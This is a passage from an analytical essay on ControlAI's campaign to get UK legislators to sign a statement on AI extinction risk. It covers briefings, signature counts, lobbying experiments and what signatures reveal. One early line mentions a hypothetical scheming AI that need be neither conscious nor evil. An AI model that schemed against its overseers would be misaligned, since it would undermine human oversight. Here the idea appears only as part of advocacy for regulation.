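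Other members accepted that the danger might be real but thought somebody would deal with it. One said that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks, because that is what boards are for. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. That question works in conversation, but the campaign's theory about competition offers a better reply, which is that a board may see the risk and go ahead anyway because it expects a rival to. Some people were defeatist, arguing that governments hadn't managed to get videos of suicides off the internet and so could hardly control something more powerful. García Martínez answers that this failure is a reason to act before a technology is released. Others assumed that a scheming machine would have to be conscious or evil, so she sometimes explains, before anyone asks, that it needn't be either.

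When a reader asked why the first account didn't mention China, García Martínez replied that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable, and that the subject was too big for a short reply. Her answer is incomplete for a sceptical MP, who can agree that the race is undesirable and still want to know what happens if Britain and its allies stop and China doesn't. The Canadian statement addresses that question by demanding mutual verification, but the UK statement doesn't address it.

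She had expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently, but party mattered less than personal history. Members reacted differently if they had studied computer science, worked on a related law or had a child in the technology industry. So did those who had worked on environmental problems, where, as with AI, each country gains by letting others make the sacrifice. The advisers made the same case to every party. The only difference she mentions is that they could ask Labour members to hold their own government to its promise. She favours consistency because it is honest, and also because parliamentarians talk to each other and would soon notice if the message changed.

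### The request, and what comes after it

The advisers then ask for a signature. The UK statement is four sentences long and does not define "binding regulation", but ControlAI had specific measures in mind. In the same exchange with readers, García Martínez listed an independent regulator and a licence for training any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a size that leading developers had already passed. Large cloud computing providers would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. The regulator could ban some things, including superintelligence and AI that improves itself. A member who asked about policy could presumably have heard all this, but signing the statement did not commit anyone to it.

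The MP whose question prompted the advisers to suggest next steps had complained, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez contrasts superintelligence with poor bus service that keeps constituents from getting to work. That problem is specific and local, and the MP knows whom to press about it. No single legislator can do much about superintelligence, so a briefing that stops after describing the size of the danger is likely to leave the member discouraged or convinced that dealing with it is someone else's job.

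The advisers suggest steps a backbencher can take, such as asking a minister a question, speaking in a debate or supporting an amendment. These acts are small, but colleagues and journalists notice them, and ControlAI can check whether they happened. Alfour told a critic that the group aims for a series of public political acts, each harder and more important than the last. By May 2026, lgonza and the co-author had counted 20 public statements on extinction risk from the briefings.

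### From ten supporters to a hundred

García Martínez divides the growth of the UK list into phases. The first supporter was the hardest to get because the advisers had no names to show, their explanation was still rough, and anyone who signed risked looking foolish alone. After about ten had signed, the list grew steadily as the team gave more briefings. At 40 or 50 it began to grow faster, because supporters introduced the advisers to colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and members saw people they trusted on the list. More constituents were also writing.

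The published totals fit this account up to the end of 2025. If a third of the first 70 or so people briefed had signed, the list had about two dozen names in mid-May of that year. California Insider reported that it passed 100 in the week of 11 December, which would mean it had grown by about eleven names a month. Growth then slowed to about five names a month, although García Martínez wrote in February 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, counted 112 supporters that February, and by 5 May there were 125.

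She was partly describing speeches and debates, which did become more frequent that winter, and the team had begun asking existing supporters for other things. Still, a self-reinforcing process should have kept accelerating for longer. Perhaps the campaign had already signed up most of the people who were easy to persuade.

García Martínez also names two causes outside ControlAI's control: the spread of sexualised deepfakes, and AI progress fast enough for people to notice in daily life. She was taken aback the first time she saw a self-driving car in her own street. Both causes would have made later briefings easier even if no member had recommended ControlAI to a colleague. Members who saw their friends sign were also reading the news, so nobody can tell from the rising total which of these influenced them.

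### Constituents

ControlAI has an online tool that helps people write to their own representatives. Andrea reports that between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the US and the UK used the group's tools to send over 160,000 messages, about five each. ControlAI's mailing list has over 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK, and lgonza and a co-author say the British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails. So most of the 160,000 messages went to American lawmakers.

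They estimate that the UK emails alone led to between five and ten signatures, or one for every thousand to two thousand emails. That is a low rate compared with briefings, but an email costs the campaign almost nothing. By convention MPs deal with their own constituents, so their offices usually send some kind of reply, though it may not mean much. Under García Martínez's second account, one reader described an MP whose team sent automated responses or sympathetic letters carefully worded to promise nothing. Another answered that an MP might not notice one person's messages but would notice many people writing every week.

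The emails may have had a larger effect than the estimate shows. García Martínez thinks they made the subject more prominent, so MPs who had heard from constituents were more willing to accept a meeting. A signature that followed would count as the result of the briefing. lgonza and the co-author say that the emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025 and doesn't explain most of the recruitment. But about four fifths of the signatories were added after mid-May 2025, so the timing hardly rules the emails out.

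Seeing an MP in person is probably more effective than emailing. Most MPs hold surgeries, regular sessions where constituents can raise problems with them. According to *AI safety we are not getting through*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an MP's office spends a few seconds on a campaign email, if anyone reads it at all, while a surgery gives a constituent 10 to 15 minutes of the MP's attention. PauseAI also organises lobbying days, when its members visit their representatives. These meetings avoid ControlAI's original difficulty, since constituents have a claim on their MP's time that a policy adviser from London lacks.

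Constituents are usually less practised than the advisers, so Torchbearer Community trains them. *Cheat Sheet*, a page of notes for volunteers in the US, condenses García Martínez's advice to test new arguments on staffers, not to change course because of two or three reactions, and to accept coffee when it's offered. It adds figures to cite, such as a poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI needs rules. ControlAI has also set up local groups in the UK, called Citizens Chapters. Nobody has published figures on how many legislators sign after meeting a trained volunteer. Such figures would help show whether the method works for people who don't do it for a living.

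### The funnel in numbers

The UK has roughly 1,700 legislators: 650 MPs, about 800 peers and, in early May 2026, 279 members of the three devolved legislatures. ControlAI says it wrote to all of them. The table follows the campaign from that first contact to 5 May 2026, using totals from lgonza and the co-author. The third row is estimated by applying their conversion rate to all 160 meetings.

| Stage | Number | Share of all UK legislators |
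|---|---|---|
| Legislators | about 1,700 | 100% |
| Meetings | 160 or more | about 9% |
| Signed after a briefing | about 78 | about 5% |
| Signed by any route | 125 | about 7% |
| Public statements on extinction risk | 20 | at most 1% |

lgonza and the co-author put the share who signed at 8.9%. That would be right if there were about 1,400 legislators, which is close to the membership of the two Westminster houses alone. But their 125 signatories include 32 from the devolved legislatures, so they appear to have counted the devolved members who signed and left out those who didn't. The campaign has in fact done better among devolved members, about 11% of whom signed, than at Westminster, where about 6% did. Some of the devolved support may not have lasted long, because Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May, two days after the count.

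lgonza and the co-author report that 48.5% of briefed legislators who were not already supporters went on to sign, and ControlAI gives this conversion rate as "1 in 2". That is a high rate for a request from strangers. But about nine in ten legislators never took a meeting. They are probably less interested in AI, less worried about it or more cautious about signing things, so fewer than half of them would likely sign if briefed.

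The rate also excludes anyone who signed without a meeting or agreed before the meeting began, and there seem to be many such people. If briefings produced about 78 signatures, some 47 others, more than a third of the list, came by another route. Constituents' emails account for five to ten of those. ControlAI invites any MP or peer who is happy to appear on its page to send "a quick email", and some of the rest presumably did so after hearing from a colleague or adviser. The campaign's reach therefore looks wider than the number of meetings suggests. But a fair number of signatories may never have been briefed, which makes it harder to assume that everyone on the list has understood the argument.

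In May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed. If that rate held for the first 70 and 48.5% of all 160 signed, then about 60% of those briefed later must have signed. By then the advisers had more practice and a longer list of signatories to show, and they were meeting more people through introductions, who were likely to be sympathetic already. Some of the difference may come from when signatures were counted, since a member who was briefed in early 2025 and signed that autumn would count as a signatory only in the later figure.

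There is no comparison group of similar legislators whom ControlAI deliberately left alone, so it is impossible to say how many of the 78 would have signed something similar anyway as AI filled the news. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge this, but argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause because parliamentarians had spoken out so strongly about extinction only in the UK. This is a reasonable explanation for why the list exists, since somebody had to write a statement and take it to legislators. It doesn't show how much a briefing changes a legislator's mind. To learn that, ControlAI would have to choose at random whom to brief first, as researchers studying other kinds of lobbying have done.

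### Who did the counting, and what readers made of it

Most of these figures were published by people with a stake in them. lgonza and the co-author, whose group Torchbearer Community works with ControlAI, took their data on the campaign from ControlAI's impact report, its website and conversations with its staff. They conclude that the campaign recruited about as fast as any of eight other British campaigns and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. They say they published the assessment openly so that others could criticise it, but by June 2026 nobody had left a comment on it.

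Outsiders can check the signatories' names on a public page, but not the number of meetings or refusals, or who signed after which conversation. ControlAI could settle much of this by publishing an anonymous list with a date for each first email, meeting and signature.

Readers had been more critical in February 2026, in the discussion under *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*. In that post Alfour argued that most organisations in the field avoid talking about extinction and that ControlAI's results showed they needn't. One reader counted 35 MPs among the 112 names and doubted that 35 out of 650 was impressive. On 3 February an MP had put down an early day motion calling for limits on AI chatbots, especially for children, and 33 MPs had signed it. MPs sign such motions to record an opinion, and Parliament hardly ever debates them. From this the reader concluded that plenty of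 MPs dislike AI and that getting about 35 of them to sign something against it isn't hard. The reader also looked up what five of the MPs on ControlAI's list had said about AI and found that only Ben Lake had spoken about superintelligence.

The motion is a useful but imperfect comparison, because protecting children from chatbots is a much easier cause to sign up to than preventing human extinction, and the motion came from a fellow MP. ControlAI was an unknown group, and staffers had called its text unsignable. Alfour answered that experts had been wrong to say politicians couldn't hear about extinction, and the list does prove that. The reader replied that the post had also treated ControlAI's approach as better than other organisations' work on testing AI models or advising governments. Thirty-five signatures are weak evidence for that broader claim.

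One reader of García Martínez's first account raised a different objection, that if a small non-profit could get officials to act by frightening them, lobbyists with something pleasant to offer should find it even easier. Another replied that this would be true only if parliamentarians were won over by whoever reached them first. García Martínez's own numbers give the first reader some support. Most of the people she met knew little about AI, and about 45 minutes was enough to persuade a third of them to sign. A well-prepared visitor from an AI company might do as well with the same people the following week.

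Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step and that the main obstacle is how few people have heard the argument. A sceptical reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. The reader thought attention might be enough for the first kind, but that the second would require politicians to accept the underlying worldview. Alfour objected that this was easy to say in hindsight, when the statements existed and the laws did not, and asked for a definition of "real" that meant more than "hasn't been done yet".

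Another reader asked whether ten times the staff and money could bring in 350 MPs, a majority of the Commons. One reason to doubt this is that three advisers were enough to write to every legislator in the country, so a larger team would mostly be writing again to people who had already ignored the campaign.

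## Do briefings, constituent messages and colleagues' signatures change what lawmakers do?

Legislators who agreed to meet ControlAI's advisers were probably already more sympathetic than the rest, so the share who signed can't show how much the meeting changed their minds. Political scientists studying other campaigns have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which legislators a group lobbies. Any later difference between the lobbied legislators and the rest that is too big to be chance must then come from the lobbying. Most of these experiments took place in US state legislatures and concerned ordinary bills on subjects such as school bullying and veterans' benefits.

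### Messages from constituents

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published one of these experiments in 2009. Volunteers emailed a random selection of New Hampshire legislators in support of an upcoming bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, these legislators received about three emails each and were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those who received none. The essay attributes the effect to the small number of people each New Hampshire legislator represents, which is about 3,000, so three emails amount to one per thousand constituents. A British MP represents roughly 100,000 people and would have to receive about 100 emails to match that rate. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent a little over 10,000 emails, or about 15 per MP.

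Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reprints a conclusion in which Bergan suggests that phone calls might work even better. He and Rick Cole tested calls in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes how a consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and immediately connected those who were willing to their legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. Those assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The effect did not detectably vary with the number of calls or the legislator's party.

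Both results were statistically significant, so chance alone would seldom produce gaps that large. But Michigan's legislature has only 148 seats, too few to estimate the effect precisely, and small experiments with significant results tend to overstate the effect they find. Bergan also warns that bullying received little publicity and that the parties had no clear positions on it, and expects calls to matter less on publicised and polarising issues.

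Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. ControlAI's advisers cite a national poll, which gives an MP no information about his or her own constituency. Local figures might persuade more MPs, if they look at them. But after a later field experiment, Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, concluded that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion.

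Personal messages probably count for more than copied ones. In 2011 the Congressional Management Foundation asked senior staff in the US Congress how much weight they gave to different kinds of contact. They ranked visits from constituents above individually written messages, those messages above lobbyists, and form letters last, though most said that even a form letter had some influence. *Writing Your Representatives* points out that staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* reports a survey of state legislators in which the number of messages made no difference to how they responded on prominent issues, and a larger number made them less responsive on obscure ones. The paper suggests this is because an extra email now costs almost nothing to send, so receiving many emails no longer shows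 that people care.

Three emails like Bergan's would now be easy to miss in New Hampshire. In 2025 people registered views online more than 170,000 times on bills before state House committees, an average of 179 per bill, according to Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?*. Registering a view online takes less effort than writing an email, however, and the organisation's staff have heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard these entries, though that is hearsay.

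The form letter on ControlAI's website is also weak because it raises the danger only in general terms, whereas Bergan's volunteers asked for a vote on a particular bill. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that 19,000 messages would give a campaign about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of one vote in Congress. ControlAI's supporters have sent American lawmakers up to 150,000, which would give about an 8% chance if they had all concerned the same vote. The estimate is little better than a guess, because it scales up the two state experiments to a much larger legislature.

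Campaigns must also persuade people to write, and frightening them may not help. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes how Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph about threats to the reader's food supply or health made people more concerned but reduced the number who signed a petition by 15% and 13% respectively. Levine and Kline think that people who feel threatened become less generous with their time and money. Extinction is also a personal threat, so warning people about it might have the same effect. ControlAI's supporters have sent around five messages each, so fear hasn't stopped them from writing, but the group could easily test a calmer email on half its list. In another experiment that Magee describes, 3.7% of a healthcare group's members signed a pledge after a standard email, compared with 11% after an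 email that quoted their own past survey answers.

### Briefings

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist now at the University of Chicago, has run the experiments that most resemble a ControlAI briefing. In 2015 he worked with a staffer from the cross-party veterans' caucus in a southern state legislature. He randomly chose four of 16 veterans' bills for each of 76 legislators, and the staffer asked to meet each legislator to explain what those four would do and cost. The caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All 76 agreed to a meeting, and the staffer saw 74 in person.

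Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the staffer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. The difference is 5.4 points, with a standard error of 2.2, so the real effect was probably between 1 and 10 points. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer said that talking to 20 legislators convinced one of them to cosponsor a bill, a "relatively modest effect".

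Most of the extra support came from legislators who already tended to back the sponsor's other bills. One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error, and legislators whose briefings mentioned it were 16 points less likely to cosponsor that bill. The standard error was 12 points, so this is only weak evidence that they were weighing what they heard. A ControlAI adviser wants the legislator to sign, and so doesn't present the case against signing in the same way.

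In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with people seeking legislators' support for proposals. Each row of the table compares legislators' public support for a proposal with and without lobbying. The adjusted effect accounts for differences in the bills' popularity.

| Who lobbied | Legislators | What they provided | Support without lobbying | Support with lobbying | Adjusted effect (standard error) |
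|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | 81 | A meeting about four veterans' bills | 16.3% cosponsored | 13.5% | −1.2 points (2.1) |
| A college's lobbyist, 2016 | 210 | Emails with a one-page report | 2.9% tweeted | 1.4% | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| The same lobbyist, 2017 | 206 | The report by email and post | 3.4% tweeted | 2.4% | −0.9 points (1.7) |
| Head of a college association, 2018 | 196 | An email with economic forecasts | 0% tweeted | 0% | 0.0 points (0.0) |

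The first experiment is the most relevant to ControlAI. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and interviewed its members on his public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him in their offices, hoping they would publicly put their names to something. ControlAI's advisers do much the same, but with far fewer existing connections to legislators. His meetings had no detectable effect, and the result makes an average gain of more than about three points unlikely.

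The caucus staffer took part again and gave the same information to a different random group. Those legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills they had heard about, but the random draw had happened to give the staffer two unusually popular bills. Adjusting for that reduces the effect to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral staffer more than a lobbyist. This is plausible, and the 2015 result supports it, but the 2016 figures alone don't establish it, because the staffer's effect isn't clearly above zero and the gap of about five points between the staffer and the advocate could easily be chance.

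The other three experiments are less relevant to a 45-minute meeting. In 2016 and 2017 the college's lobbyist asked every legislator for a tweet but sent the report to only some of them, so the comparison shows whether a page of facts makes a request more effective. In 2018 no legislators tweeted.

Camp and colleagues mention two other experiments. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, by Christian Grose and colleagues, lobbying legislators' staff over dinner raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, while lobbying them in the capitol building had no reliable effect. This result gives some support to García Martínez's rule about always accepting the coffee, although Portcullis House is a parliamentary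 building rather than a restaurant.

### What colleagues pass on

ControlAI's advisers believe that each signature makes the next one easier to get. That would be cue-taking, in which lawmakers adopt a position because a trusted colleague holds it. But friends in a legislature tend to agree anyway, so two who sign the same statement may not have influenced each other.

In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), Zelizer avoided this difficulty by tracking how the effects of randomly assigned briefings spread between legislators who shared a set of offices. Because chance decided who was briefed on which bill, extra support among a briefed legislator's suitemates probably came from the briefing. This indirect effect was about 80% as large as the direct one, according to LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019). If 20 briefings won one cosponsor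 directly, they would win slightly less than one more among suitemates. The 80% is a ratio of two small and uncertain numbers, so it could be far off.

This is the best evidence that ControlAI's theory of growth could be right. But Zelizer's legislators worked beside the colleague who influenced them. A name on a website is a weaker cue, while a personal introduction, which ControlAI also asks for, is closer to what the experiment measured. Zelizer also found that legislators take cues late in the life of a bill, presumably because they must soon take a position and want to see what others are doing. An open statement never comes to a vote, so an MP can put off deciding indefinitely.

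A second source of evidence for cue-taking is now in doubt. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2015) reanalysed the New Mexico experiment, assuming that legislators talk to one another, and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had found. A year later Coppock published a correction because a coding error had affected the results.

Group discussion may help too. Zelizer also randomised which bills a bipartisan caucus discussed at its meetings. Discussion raised support, most of all among members of the opposite party to the sponsor, who had been reluctant to back a rival's bill even when they agreed with its politics. But bills rarely changed, according to one summary, *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*. ControlAI's list includes members of several parties, so a cross-party meeting hosted by existing supporters might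 do more than another round of emails.

### Why lobbyists visit people who already agree with them

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Researchers noticed this in the 1960s and found it odd, since those are the votes a lobbyist least needs to win. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that it makes sense if lobbyists mainly help legislators with their work. A legislator cares about many issues but lacks the time and staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist who specialises in one of them can provide research, a draft speech or a count of likely votes, so that a legislator who already cares about the issue can do more about it.

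Hall and Deardorff present lobbying as a budget problem. A legislator has a total effort *e* to divide between issue A and everything else. If a unit of progress takes *c*ₐ effort on issue A and *c*ₒ elsewhere, the legislator can achieve any combination of progress *P*ₐ and *P*ₒ for which *c*ₐ*P*ₐ + *c*ₒ*P*ₒ = *e*. A lobbyist who writes a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway has in effect increased *e*, and the legislator may spend most of the saved time on other issues, such as bus services. A lobbyist who offers to help with an amendment, provided the legislator's assistant works on it too, has lowered *c*ₐ. Progress on issue A now takes less effort relative to everything else, so the legislator does more about it and perhaps less about bus services. Neither kind of help changes what the legislator wants. Hall and Deardorff call the second kind a matching grant and think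 that most lobbying works this way.

According to the theory, lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, seldom approach the uncommitted and leave opponents alone. Legislators will give time to groups they agree with even if those groups have no money or votes to offer. Lobbying will make allies work harder but won't change how much anyone else does. Most legislators who accept a briefing on AI should therefore already care about the subject or a related one, such as online safety or defence.

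ControlAI's recruitment fits the theory only in part, because the group got meetings with backbenchers without having donations to offer. Donations do help secure meetings, though. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2015) had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were campaign donors, and randomised whether the office was told so. They report that members identified as donors got a hearing more readily than those who appeared to be ordinary constituents.

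ControlAI wrote to everybody, which fits this account badly. Most of the people García Martínez met were new to the subject, so they can hardly have been committed allies. Hall and Deardorff accept that some lobbying aims to change minds, though they think this is relatively uncommon. Lobbying about a danger that most legislators have never considered may be one of the exceptions, because campaigners must first persuade some legislators to become allies.

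The theory is more useful for explaining what lawmakers do after they sign. Signing takes a minute, so a subsidy hardly matters. A speech or a private member's bill takes an office weeks, and ControlAI drafts such bills itself. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a few enthusiasts will do most of that work, and a hundred more lukewarm signatories would add little. ControlAI would then do better to help the enthusiasts, especially any who chair a committee, since a chair achieves more with the same effort.

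### From veterans' bills to human extinction

Nearly half of the legislators ControlAI briefed signed the statement, while Zelizer's staffer persuaded about one in 20 to cosponsor a bill. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Zelizer subtracted the support a bill would have had anyway, and ControlAI has no such baseline. The nearest substitute is the roughly 3% of UK legislators who signed without a briefing. Greater sympathy among those who accepted a meeting explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because many of the others may never have read the statement. Briefings almost certainly produce signatures, but it is much less clear whether they would change votes, since even cosponsorship, which commits a legislator to a bill's costs and clauses, rose by only about five points in Zelizer's study.

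One good reason to expect a larger effect on AI than on veterans' bills is that new information should influence people more when they have little of it. Most politicians already have a view of veterans, but when Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed US local officials about AI in 2022 and 2023, many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. The harms they expected included surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. However, the lobbying experiments tracked what legislators did on current bills over a few weeks or months, so they can't show whether a briefing in 2025 still affects an MP in 2027.

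The results on constituents' messages seem less likely to carry over. They came from small districts and low-profile bills on which party leaders had not taken a firm position. ControlAI's original statement was a comparable request, at least for Labour members, because it repeated a promise in their manifesto. Asking them to support a ban on superintelligence is different, because the government has rejected one. MPs who vote against their party's instructions can lose a promotion or even their membership of the parliamentary party, and a few dozen emails will seldom outweigh that risk. Peers, who make up nearly half of all UK legislators, have no constituents.

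Zelizer's findings on briefings should apply best to peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who have little staff, like the part-time legislators in the southern state he studied. Congress is a poor match because it has large specialist staffs.

British experiments don't fill the gap. *Is lobbying really effective?* (John, 2009) studied the tactics that local interest groups use on elected representatives. During the Brexit disputes of summer 2019, researchers and the People's Vote campaign ran an experiment, described on LSE's politics blog, that tested how to get supporters to contact their representatives but not how the representatives responded.

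Camp and colleagues raise a more general doubt, which statisticians call the piranha problem because a tank can't hold many piranhas without them eating one another. A legislator's vote can't respond strongly and independently to emails, calls, briefings, colleagues, party managers and the press all at once, because the vote doesn't vary enough. Some of the published effects must be too large or depend on circumstances that seldom recur. The 20-point effect of three emails is the most likely example.

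### How to test an AI briefing

ControlAI could run a good experiment without turning anyone away. Its advisers can't see everybody in the same week, so some legislators have to wait. The group could randomly pick half of those who agree to a meeting to have it at once, and the rest to have it four months later. Researchers would compare the two halves just before the second half had their meetings. Everyone compared would have agreed to meet, which removes the main weakness of the existing figures.

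An experiment with 160 legislators, about as many as ControlAI has briefed in the UK, would clearly show an effect on signatures if it were close to as large as the campaign believes. Effects on behaviour would be harder to detect. If 12.5% of briefed legislators spoke publicly about extinction risk during the four months, compared with 3% of those still waiting for a briefing, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 60% of the time. Running it in several parliaments at once would help by adding participants. Scotland and Wales would be useful places to include because the campaign had never approached many of the members elected there in May 2026.

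Signatures shouldn't be the main outcome, because the adviser asks for one at the end of the meeting and some people will sign to be polite. Researchers could instead count questions, speeches and amendments in the official record, using coders who don't know which members have been briefed. They could also send every participant a short confidential survey from a university, asking how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which laws they would vote for. If briefed members signed more often but gave the same answers as those still waiting, the briefing would have made them more willing to sign but changed little else.

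A variation could test whether the messenger matters. Staff from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, Parliament's impartial research service, could give half of the briefings, covering the same evidence and the main objections to it. This would repeat the comparison between Zelizer's staffer and the veterans' advocate. ControlAI would risk persuading fewer members with a balanced account, but those who gave their support after hearing the objections would be harder for later lobbyists to dissuade.

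The influence of colleagues is easier to study, because the experiment could use the emails that ControlAI already sends. Half of the legislators, chosen at random, would get the usual invitation, and the other half would get one that named two signatories from their own party. About 9% of UK legislators have taken a meeting. With some 850 legislators in each group, the experiment would probably detect a rise to 13%. A similar experiment could compare the statement with and without the word "extinction".

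Legislators talk to each other, so some of those still waiting for a briefing would hear about it from colleagues who had already had one. This would make the briefings look less effective than they were. Zelizer dealt with this by recording who worked near whom and measuring the spread directly. In Westminster, researchers could randomise by groups of neighbouring offices and check whether members next door to a briefed MP also started to sign.

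## What does a signature show about the lawmaker who gives it?

Everyone on ControlAI's UK list agreed to the same four sentences, but they may have had different reasons. Some may believe that AI could kill everyone, while others may only think that the biggest AI companies need a law of some kind, a position in Labour's manifesto. An MP may have signed because constituents wrote in, or a peer because a friend had arranged the meeting and refusing would have been awkward. Some may also have wanted the free publicity of appearing on a public list of people worried about national security.

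ControlAI's own descriptions favour reading a signature as belief in the risk. ControlAI says on its UK work page that over 100 lawmakers support its "campaign on preventing extinction risk from AI", although the statement they signed attributes the warning about extinction to experts and asks only for regulation. ControlAI adds, on a page aimed at the public, that the lawmakers gave their support partly because they had received thousands of messages. But lgonza and a co-author estimate that emails alone probably account for only five to ten of the signatures, so the messages can't be the main reason unless they work indirectly.

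### Taking a position

David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) assumes that members of the US Congress care only about re-election, and works out how they would then spend their time. They would advertise to get their names known, and claim credit for things voters can see, such as a new bridge. They would also take positions, which means publicly stating a view on something their audience cares about. Voters reward the statement itself, so a member who speaks up for a bill gains about as much whether the bill passes or fails.

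Extinction risk suits position-taking because any backbencher can go on record as opposed to human extinction, even though none can plausibly claim credit for preventing it. On the eve of a Commons debate in November 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quoted the Plaid Cymru MP in the Cambrian News, which covers his constituency. Lake said he was proud to be leading the first debate on the subject in the chamber and that Plaid Cymru was "at the forefront" of it. This fits Mayhew's description of position-taking, but it is not evidence that Lake was insincere, since an MP who was terrified of superintelligence would also talk to the local paper.

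The theory explains signatures from the House of Lords less well, because its members, who make up over a third of the list, have no voters to please. They must have another audience in mind, which could be their colleagues. In *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel studied when members of the US House added their names to bills, and concluded that the timing fitted an attempt to tell colleagues about a bill better than an attempt to impress voters. ControlAI's argument about common knowledge is similar, since it holds that each name shows other parliamentarians that the subject is respectable.

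### When a signature is informative

A signature is evidence of belief only if believers are likelier to sign than other people. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio:

odds of belief after signing = odds of belief before signing × (share of believers who sign ÷ share of non-believers who sign)

A campaign's conversion rate doesn't show how many signatories believe that extinction is a real danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five lawmakers leaves a briefing convinced of the danger and that 90% of them sign. Suppose that 40% of the unconvinced sign too, because they want some regulation or are being polite. Half of all those briefed would then sign, which is close to ControlAI's reported conversion rate of 48.5%, but only 36% of the signatories would be convinced. The rate could be the same if every signatory were convinced. Now suppose the campaign asked the same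 lawmakers for something that might hurt their chances of promotion, and 60% of the convinced agreed but only 5% of the rest. Only 16% of the lawmakers would agree, but three quarters of those would be convinced.

Making an endorsement harder to give helps show what a lawmaker believes only if the difficulty deters non-believers more than believers. A tedious form would deter both about equally. A speech takes any member an afternoon, but it would deter non-believers more because they would have to defend an idea they privately find silly when somebody interrupts.

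Signing ControlAI's statement has become less risky for lawmakers over time. The first few had no large group of colleagues to join, while the hundredth joined 99 others, some of them former cabinet ministers. Early signatures are therefore better evidence of conviction than later ones, and each new signature becomes weaker evidence as the campaign succeeds in making signing safer.

Signing was also harder for some members than for others. Labour MPs were repeating their own manifesto, and opposition MPs could remind the government of a promise it hadn't kept. A Conservative who distrusts regulation gave up more. lgonza and a co-author class the UK statement as a "high" commitment, but they describe the top of their scale as publicly backing specific legislation at some risk to one's career. The statement mentions no specific legislation, so it probably belongs in the middle.

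### Early day motions and cosponsored bills

The closest British equivalent to ControlAI's statement is the early day motion, such as the one on chatbots that 33 MPs had signed. Smart (2022) notes in *What is an Early Day Motion?* that MPs submitted eight on one day in April 2022 and debated none of them. According to the Commons website, 70 or 80 motions get more than 100 signatures in an average session, though PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now* questions the website's numbers. By that standard, the 44 MPs on ControlAI's list are not an unusually large number.

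Signatures are evidence of MPs' views, at least in bulk. Votes in the Commons reveal little about individual MPs, because most vote as their party tells them and opposition parties vote tactically. Kellermann (2012), in *Estimating Ideal Points in the British House of Commons*, instead estimated MPs' positions from their signatures on early day motions, and got more believable results. MPs can't sign against a motion, and one who leaves it unsigned may disagree with it or may just not sign many, so the method accounts for MPs' reluctance to sign as well as their views. It also draws on many motions, and a single signature is much weaker evidence, particularly from an MP who signs hundreds. Anyone who doubts ControlAI's list could check how many other causes the MPs on it have signed up to.

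Lawmakers may also have electoral motives. In *Sponsoring Early Day Motions in the British House of Commons* (2013), Kellermann found that MPs in closely contested seats introduced more motions than those in safe ones, and that MPs who sponsored more motions did better at elections. This fits Mayhew's account, although energetic MPs may both write more motions and win more votes. However, Parker and Caltabiano found in *The logic of parliamentary action* (2020) that after the Brexit referendum, MPs who had backed Leave in constituencies that voted Remain sponsored more motions but were still more likely to lose their seats in 2017.

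They also found that Remain-supporting MPs in Leave constituencies changed sides when the Commons voted on starting Britain's exit. These MPs had campaigned on one of the best-known questions in British politics, so they understood the position they were taking. But both main parties had told their MPs to vote for starting the exit, and their voters wanted it. Lawmakers would presumably abandon a position on superintelligence more easily, since few constituents have asked about it.

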